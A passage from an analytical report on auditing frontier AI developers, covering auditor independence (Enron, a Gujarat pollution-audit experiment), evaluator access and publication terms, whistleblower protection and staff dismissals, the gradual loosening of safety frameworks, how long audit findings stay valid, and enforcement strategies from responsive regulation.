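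Moore and colleagues also describe how small concessions can grow over four years. In the example of the 100 hazardous tasks, the auditor might start by letting the developer discount a break-in that used a leftover password, which is debatable. In the second year, the developer discounts three more successes on weaker grounds, and the auditor can't easily object without questioning the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor accepts an exclusion that plainly breaks the rules of the test and hopes the developer will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and developer are working together to cover up the violation.

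Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had once been famous for its independence. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) recall that its founder refused to give way to a client "for all the money in the city of Chicago". The firm still had an internal group to uphold its standards when it audited Enron, but its top managers overruled that group's advice on the account.

The evidence that hiring and firing cause the drift is weaker than these stories suggest. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which audits got worse the longer the auditor worked for the client, but they concede that the evidence on hiring and firing is indirect. Researchers also disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors.

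### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings.

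Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, moved about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
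4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so they could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
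| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particles, while the repeat readings showed that 59% were.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system than under the old one. The difference therefore can't be explained by honest firms being more likely to choose the new system.

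About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings cuts the estimate to as little as 0.11. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

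Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, a flat fee does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

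The experiment is mainly evidence about lying, because an auditor who reports a reading that nobody took knows the report is false. But random assignment and payment from a central fund should also help with sincere bias, because they remove much of the reason to please the client, and a repeat reading exposes a wrong number whatever the auditor believed. The old system in Gujarat also casts doubt on one of Moore and colleagues' proposals, to make companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, because its three-year limit did not keep auditors honest.

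### A few auditors and a few clients

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. In the first year of their experiment, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier AI model in depth. Those organisations also specialise, so a random draw might assign auditors without the right expertise, such as biologists to a search for hidden objectives. A regulator could instead draw from the two or three groups qualified for each subject, which would at least stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

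Repeat checks would have to be more frequent for AI auditors with few clients than for plant auditors in Gujarat. If each audit has a 20% chance of being repeated, a team that audits 15 plants a year, the maximum in Gujarat, has about a 4% chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the power of 15). An AI auditor with two clients would have a 64% chance. The threat of a ban is also less credible, since a regulator with four auditors would lose a quarter of them by banning one. Only some of the work can be checked by repeating it. A second auditor can rerun the 100 hazardous tasks and compare scores, but there is no comparable measure of whether managers listen to their safety staff.

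The central fund is the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues put the minimum price of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, so if six developers each needed one, the fund would have to raise at least $6 million. Without a fund, an auditor in such a small field can hardly avoid depending on its clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To stay below 15%, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay.

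A fund would not give auditors access, though. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to come back.

### Who evaluates AI models in late 2026

Most of the outside evaluators with privileged access are small specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio. Developers usually decide whom to admit and negotiate the terms separately with each. The terms differ widely, even for the same evaluator:

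| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol with and without safeguards, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR, but Anthropic can demand redactions in set categories |
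| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrower reviews | Anthropic has to approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data and staff, for four claims | Apollo, but OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | The internals of models during training | Goodfire will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

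METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers therefore know to be cautious, but they can't tell what METR would have written without this requirement.

Apollo's terms are better on this point. As Mowshowitz quotes them, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would at least know that something was missing. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

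As well as having a say over documents, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article also reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI, after initially being invited for two. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

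Public information about who pays evaluators is less complete. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but other evaluators may notice that a client could also offer to buy them.

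Government evaluators don't depend on fees from developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had access under voluntary agreements, so they still needed the company's consent.

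### Reforms and their costs

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms to keep audits separate from consulting. They also want a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They say fees should never depend on the findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

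Most of these rules would shrink a pool of experts that is already small. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in a developer, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. A long waiting period would exclude the people who know the newest models best. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

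They also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest. In Martin's summary, however, Bazerman and his co-authors argued that investors can't work out how far to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that disclosing a conflict may make the auditor more biased. A register is cheap and might expose the worst cases, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor does more.

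Standard contracts would stop a developer from offering each evaluator different terms, or from choosing whichever evaluator accepts the least access. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created for accounting firms after Enron. The history of accounting reform is discouraging. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed banning many of the services that auditors sold to their clients. The accounting firms lobbied against it, and the final rule let them continue selling consulting as long as the client disclosed the fees. Even after Enron, Congress required accounting firms to rotate only the lead partner on an audit, and did not require companies to change firms.

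### What employees can add

Employees know what the company did, and can tell auditors things that no test of a model could show. In the example of the 100 tasks, a tester can tell an auditor that the original plan allowed four weeks, or that a second run exists. The two OpenAI employees who said they had warned executives about poor monitoring were describing what managers knew.

Employees also save auditors time. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage the employees who most need to speak without their managers knowing.

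Insiders can also be wrong, since they may see only part of a decision or have a grievance. According to Voice of Sikkim, David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, hired a public relations firm when he resigned but said the decision to speak out was his alone. An auditor should look for a document or a second witness to confirm his account, but shouldn't dismiss it because he hired the firm.

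### Non-disparagement terms and legal protection

Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* describes the ban on disparaging the company as indefinite. Someone with $1 million in options might have had to risk all of it to criticise a safety report. OpenAI dropped the terms after criticism, and Altman said he wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. If nobody who left before May 2024 complained about a safety test, that doesn't show the test was sound, because they may have stayed silent to keep their options.

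California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected legal violations.

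The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent. But it mainly helps people who work in Europe, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California.

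California's new act does not include journalists or outside evaluators on its list of recipients for employees' concerns, so an employee who goes to METR instead of the attorney general may have much less protection.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of sensitive information. OpenAI said on October 1 that they had broken its policies, partly in work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three then published a letter urging OpenAI's board and safety committees to have the company admit outside assessors as promised and keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring.

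OpenAI replied on October 9 that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe the breach. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

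A public statement by Korbak supports OpenAI's denial. On September 11, he had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI seems to have tolerated open criticism, at least for a while. But general criticism of a company is different from giving an evaluator specific information, which is more useful to an audit. Both sides could also be right, since the same message can break a confidentiality rule and help an evaluator.

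Outsiders can't settle the matter while OpenAI keeps the details private. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* described a similar case in 2024, in which it was also unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Whatever the truth, employees who don't know why their colleagues were dismissed will probably tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect, without discussing the three cases, by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators.

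### When nobody sees anything to report

Better protection for whistleblowers would mostly help expose misconduct that somebody recognises, such as a shortened test or an omitted run. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for reporting it, and even bounties.

Such measures do little against convenient reasoning, and Moore and colleagues describe a similar problem in accounting. At hearings in 2000, US regulators looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly slanted an audit, but no such memo would exist if the bias was unconscious.

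An employee who no longer holds the team's view can still describe it. Robinson, for example, complained of OpenAI's optimism, but only as he left. California's new act might not protect such an employee, because a complaint about optimism doesn't necessarily identify a breach or a specific danger. An auditor could look for such doubts by interviewing people who recently joined or left the team, and by asking which results surprised them instead of whether anyone did something wrong.

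## How does a developer's trustworthiness change over time?

Even an honest auditor helped by a frank employee can only describe a developer as it is during the audit. The developer's staff, owners, rules and habits may change afterwards.

### From four weeks to one

Suppose the developer in the example tests each new model on the 100 hazardous tasks for four weeks. One release runs late, so the developer cuts the testing time by a fifth. Nothing goes wrong, and the next team treats the shorter schedule as normal. That team also runs late and cuts the new schedule by a fifth. After six cuts the test lasts about a week (28 days × 0.8⁶ = 7.3 days), although nobody decided to go from four weeks to one.

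The lack of accidents is less reassuring than it feels. If each release carried a 2% chance of a serious accident, a developer would still have an 89% chance of making six releases without one.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. Engineers found the first damage after a flight in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. The night before the launch on January 28, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. Their managers overruled them, and all seven people on board died.

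Vaughan argued that the managers had followed procedures under which O-ring damage had gradually come to count as normal, and had not knowingly broken the rules. The presidential commission on the accident put more weight on pressure and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Both accounts can be right, because people can make a first exception under pressure and then leave it in place once it seems normal.

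In the example, the team that made the first cut knew it was testing less thoroughly than planned, so it was a pressured developer. By the sixth release, the staff may never have heard of the four-week plan. If so, they are closer to a careless developer, even though their test is far worse than the first team's.

Anthropic disclosed a small departure of this kind in its public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed attempts to bring out a model's skills. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though it thought the risk of greatly underestimating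 the model's skills was low.

The explanation is plausible, since a rushed test tends to give too low a score. But the company also changed a rule soon after breaking it, and an outsider can't tell from one case whether that was learning or drift. Outsiders can at least raise the question because of the log. But NASA's engineers also documented the O-ring damage, so a written record isn't enough if readers only compare each entry with the one before.

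### Who leaves and who invests

A developer can become less cautious without anybody changing their mind. If a nine-member safety committee favors delaying a release by five to four, it loses that majority when one of the five resigns. The people most worried about a company's conduct have the strongest reason to leave it. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". David Robinson left with a similar complaint in 2026.

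Reorganisations can have the same effect, but outsiders find them hard to interpret. In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI gave a dedicated Preparedness team the technical work of testing models and maintaining the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. An auditor who had relied on the team's work would need to find out who does it now.

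New investors change what a company gains from taking risks. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said in May 2025 that this arrangement had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate. In October 2025 it replaced the arm with a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now share proportionally in any increase in value. The return on an early investment of $10 million, once limited to $1 billion, is no longer capped.

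When OpenAI completed its for-profit restructuring, Microsoft received a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. An earlier plan would have ended that control, and former employees were among those who publicly asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. According to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, officials in both states had worried about conflicts between serving the public and rewarding shareholders. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt releases. The restructuring therefore strengthened the motive to take risks but kept a body that can block them. The foundation also holds shares, and it is unclear whether it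 would use its power against its own financial interest.

Investors can also make a company more candid, since the law punishes companies that mislead investors. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) describes Anthropic as recently listed. The company told buyers of its shares things about its research that it might otherwise have announced later or more vaguely.

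### Takeovers, new leaders and government demands

A developer can also change in days. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed about half its staff within just over a week. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anyone who had counted on that board to restrain him had to reconsider that assumption.

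Governments can also force changes. On February 24, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its ban on using Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic published a much looser version of its safety framework the same day, but it had begun work on that version long before, and the ban was in a different policy. Anthropic kept the ban, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude.

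### Three policies, before and after

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each replaced a firm limit with a more flexible one:

| Developer | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Google, on weapons | 2018: a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons | 2025: no list; promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law |
| OpenAI, on release | 2023: only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | 2025: models with "High" capability, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
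| Anthropic, on pausing | 2023: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its strictest safeguards |

Google wrote its list of AI applications it would not pursue after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. When it dropped the list in February 2025, two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Google didn't hide the change, but customers and employees who had chosen the company because of the list had no way to enforce it.

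OpenAI's change is smaller than it looks in the table. In 2023 it rated a model's risk after adding safeguards, and in 2025 it rated the model's capability before adding them, so a capable model with strong safeguards could pass under either version. Other changes loosened the framework more clearly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion before release and, according to former employee Steven Adler, no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

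OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible, and would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models come close to posing them. The evidence that this happened with persuasion is mixed, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium" in 2024, but a medium rating didn't block a release.

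OpenAI's 2025 framework made an exception for risky releases by rivals, from which the critic Gary Marcus concluded that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". To use the exception, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. An outsider could verify the announcement, but the other conditions depend on OpenAI's judgement when it would badly want to release.

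Anthropic made the largest change, to its promise to pause development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It makes no such promise when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when developers feel the most pressure to cut safety.

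Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Its capability limits had proved ambiguous, since its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive about how dangerous the models were. Governments had turned towards competitiveness. And a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic added that it could have defined its future safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

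The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for it for about a year, and that the policy had always allowed such a revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. They accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what others did, and called the change "massive". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

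The critics have the stronger case about what readers were entitled to expect, because an escape clause that few people noticed did little to warn those who relied on the promise. Anthropic's reasons may still be sincere. The argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone is serious, but a company in a race would like to believe it, so it deserves the same suspicion as the seven successes that the team struck out.

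### When a limit begins to bind

A strict rule barely constrains a company until one of its models reaches the limit where the rule applies, so revisions made around that time deserve a closer look. Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude protecting its models from sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting around the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

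On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its limit on automated AI research, but wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached it. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the limit at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April it specified that this meant doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the limit would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

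Both clarifications ruled out ways a model might have crossed the limit sooner, and they would be a good example of convenient reasoning if nothing had happened after July. But on November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the limit, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had published the system card for Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, judging that this model fell short of the limit but calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a released model and the other is about the company's direction.

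A company that only wanted to avoid the limit would be very unlikely to announce that it had reached it. However, reaching the limit had come to have less serious consequences. Under version 3.0, it can trigger an outside review and, in the two situations described above, a delay, but not an unconditional pause.

OpenAI's framework began to constrain the company in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. This time the company took on more work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing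 frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. Because these changes followed a serious break-in, they are better evidence that OpenAI learns from incidents than that its framework alone would have prompted them.

Anthropic has tightened some rules too. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and the choice of reviewers has needed the Trust's approval. In October 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anthropic also finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

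A single policy revision can strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. In July 2026 Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts a public risk report. It also narrowed its promise to share the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material. But the company had presented its employees as a check on excessive redaction, and fewer of them can now perform that check.

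### Scores by year

Two indexes assess developers repeatedly. Academic researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose on topics such as their training data, computing power and users. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, for which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices from A to F.

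| Developer | Transparency, 2023 | Transparency, 2024 | Transparency, 2025 | Safety, Dec 2024 | Safety, July 2025 | Safety, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | F | D | D |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | D+ | C | C+ |
| All developers scored | 37 | 58 | 40 | – | – | – |

The average transparency score rose by 21 points and then fell by 18, but changes in method partly explain both. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit information, some of which had not been public before, and in 2025 they revised the questions. They also scored a different set of companies each year. The average for the four companies in the table rose by only 7 points and then fell by 13.5. The new questions can't fully explain Meta's fall of 29 points, since Anthropic and Google faced them too and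 fell by 5 and 6.

OpenAI's transparency score fell between 2024 and 2025 while its safety grade rose. The two can move in opposite directions because the indexes measure different things, and the safety index also changed its questions and reviewers. Neither index can show whether a company's disclosures were true, so a developer that published the false score of 19 might gain a point for publishing a score.

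### Expiry dates for audits

Suppose a developer's claims have a 10% chance each year of coming to deserve a worse grade than before. The chance that this doesn't happen in three years is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 27%. The 10% is invented, since nobody has measured the real rate.

Developers can also recover. If a developer that has slipped has a 20% chance of recovering each year, the chance that it is in the worse state after three years is 22%. Recovery lowers the risk less than one might hope, because a developer that slipped recently has had little time to recover.

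A regulator can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to rely on an audit. If the regulator will accept at most a 5% chance that the developer has become less trustworthy since the audit, it can rely on the finding for just under six months when the yearly chance of such a decline is 10%, and for less than three months when it is 20%.

Findings about a particular model go out of date much faster, sometimes because of nothing more than a change in its settings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically once one of them fails. They recommend periodic deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as safety culture, automated monitoring for fast-moving ones, and a new review after any major change. The cases above suggest which changes should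 count:

| Event | What the auditor should check again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new tools for an old one | Test scores and safeguards |
| A serious incident | The safeguard that failed, and every claim that relied on it |
| A looser safety framework | Whether following it still keeps the risk acceptable |
| A new owner, chief executive or board | Who can stop a release, and whether they would |
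| The loss of senior safety staff | Whether the remaining staff can do the tests properly |
| A government demand to change a safeguard | Whether the safeguard still works as described |

Some of these events are public, but the developer may be the only one who knows about others, such as a private government demand. An audit contract could require the developer to report them within a few days.

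Repeating audits often also takes time and money. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so if its findings expired after six months, the auditor would have to start the next one soon after finishing the last. Keeping a few auditors at the company permanently, as Anthropic now does with METR, may be cheaper than starting again each time, but it increases the risk that they adopt the company's view.

Reviews triggered by major events won't catch the developer that went from four weeks of testing to about one, because no single cut was a major event. A review on a fixed date would catch it, but only if the auditor looks back far enough. Each cut shortened the previous schedule by only 20%, but by the last one, testing was 74% shorter than at the first audit.

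## How can a regulator tell which kind of developer it faces?

A regulator that finds that a developer's testing has shrunk from four weeks to one still has to work out why. A careless developer needs better testers, but more testers won't help if the developer is hiding results. Inspectors of factories, mines and nursing homes have had the same problem for decades.

### Calculators, citizens and incompetents

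In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who had interviewed American regulators and businesses, described three kinds of firm that break rules. The amoral calculator breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. The political citizen generally obeys the law but resists rules it finds unreasonable. The incompetent organisation breaks rules because it is badly run. Kagan and Scholz matched these with deterrence, negotiation and education respectively, and warned that the wrong response does harm. A fine doesn't teach an incompetent firm how to comply, for example, and a training course gives an amoral calculator more time to cheat.

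These types fit the five grades only loosely. The incompetent organisation matches the careless developer. The calculator could be a pressured developer, or one that hides or invents results for profit. A political citizen that openly refuses to run a test has made no false claim, so it needs no grade. Convenient reasoning fits none of the grades, because the team that turned 26 successes into 19 was competent, accepted the rule and thought it was complying.

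Scholars also disagree about how to treat incompetent firms. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, describe the remedy as consultancy that helps the firm comply. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, thinks such firms should lose their licences. For AI developers, the answer probably depends on the failing. A regulator can help a company that publishes its system cards late, but a company that can't measure its models' hacking ability shouldn't release powerful models until it can.

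Evidence from Australian nursing homes casts doubt on the types themselves. A 1994 study by Valerie Braithwaite and three colleagues began by testing them, and the regulators' own thinking "did not conform" to the scheme, as Braithwaite and colleagues later put it. Valerie Braithwaite went on to identify five attitudes that firms and taxpayers take towards a regulator, which she called motivational postures. Suppose the regulator tells a nursing home to jump over a bar:

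- A committed home jumps as high as it can.
- A home that has capitulated just clears the bar.
- A resistant home disputes the regulator's right to put the bar there.
- A disengaged home pays no attention.
- A game-playing home finds a legal reading under which the bar is lower, or doesn't apply to it until later.

A posture describes how somebody feels about a particular authority. Because those feelings can change, a posture is less useful than a fixed type for predicting what a firm will do next. Individuals are also inconsistent. John Braithwaite spent three days watching the head of an American nursing home and saw her act out of concern for her residents, love of control and interest in money.

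### The enforcement pyramid

If firms don't come in stable types, a regulator can respond to what they do. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, recommend a strategy from game theory called tit for tat. The regulator cooperates first, punishes a firm that exploits its cooperation, and forgives the firm once it cooperates again.

Their enforcement pyramid turns this into a series of steps. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and, at the top, revokes it. In the example of the 100 hazardous tasks, the regulator might first ask for the original test plan. It would move on to a warning and then a fine only if the developer stalled.

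A regulator that starts gently and punishes cheating doesn't need to guess a firm's motives in advance. A calculating firm cooperates to avoid punishment. A manager who wants to do the right thing cooperates when asked, but may resent being treated as a crook and stop trying. Some evidence supports a gentle start, as Australian nursing homes improved more after visits from inspectors who used a lot of praise. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who took an inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and asked the inspector to insist on it. A worried tester at an AI developer could ask a regulator for similar help.

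Chester Bowles, a wartime American price controller, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the regulator punished the 5%. These figures should not be applied to AI developers. *Building Better Compliance* quotes Bowles while criticizing corporate enforcement for still depending too much on "aphorisms and hunches".

The pyramid also needs sanctions of intermediate severity. A regulator that can only send letters or close a company down will mostly send letters, because closure is too drastic for all but the worst offences. Scott calls this a broken pyramid and contrasts it with Ireland's 2007 consumer law, which puts compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payments between a warning and a prosecution.

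### Where escalation fails

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the objections to the enforcement pyramid. The most important one for AI is that escalating step by step may be too risky when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can copy them, and a later fine won't reverse the release. A regulator could still use the pyramid for failings that a company can correct, such as a late document, while requiring proof before any irreversible release.

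Firms also respond to their competitors and to the culture of their industry, often more than to the regulator. A developer that expects a rival to launch next week may treat a fine as a cost of keeping up. Its refusal to slow down would then be evidence of how strong the competition is as much as of what kind of developer it is.

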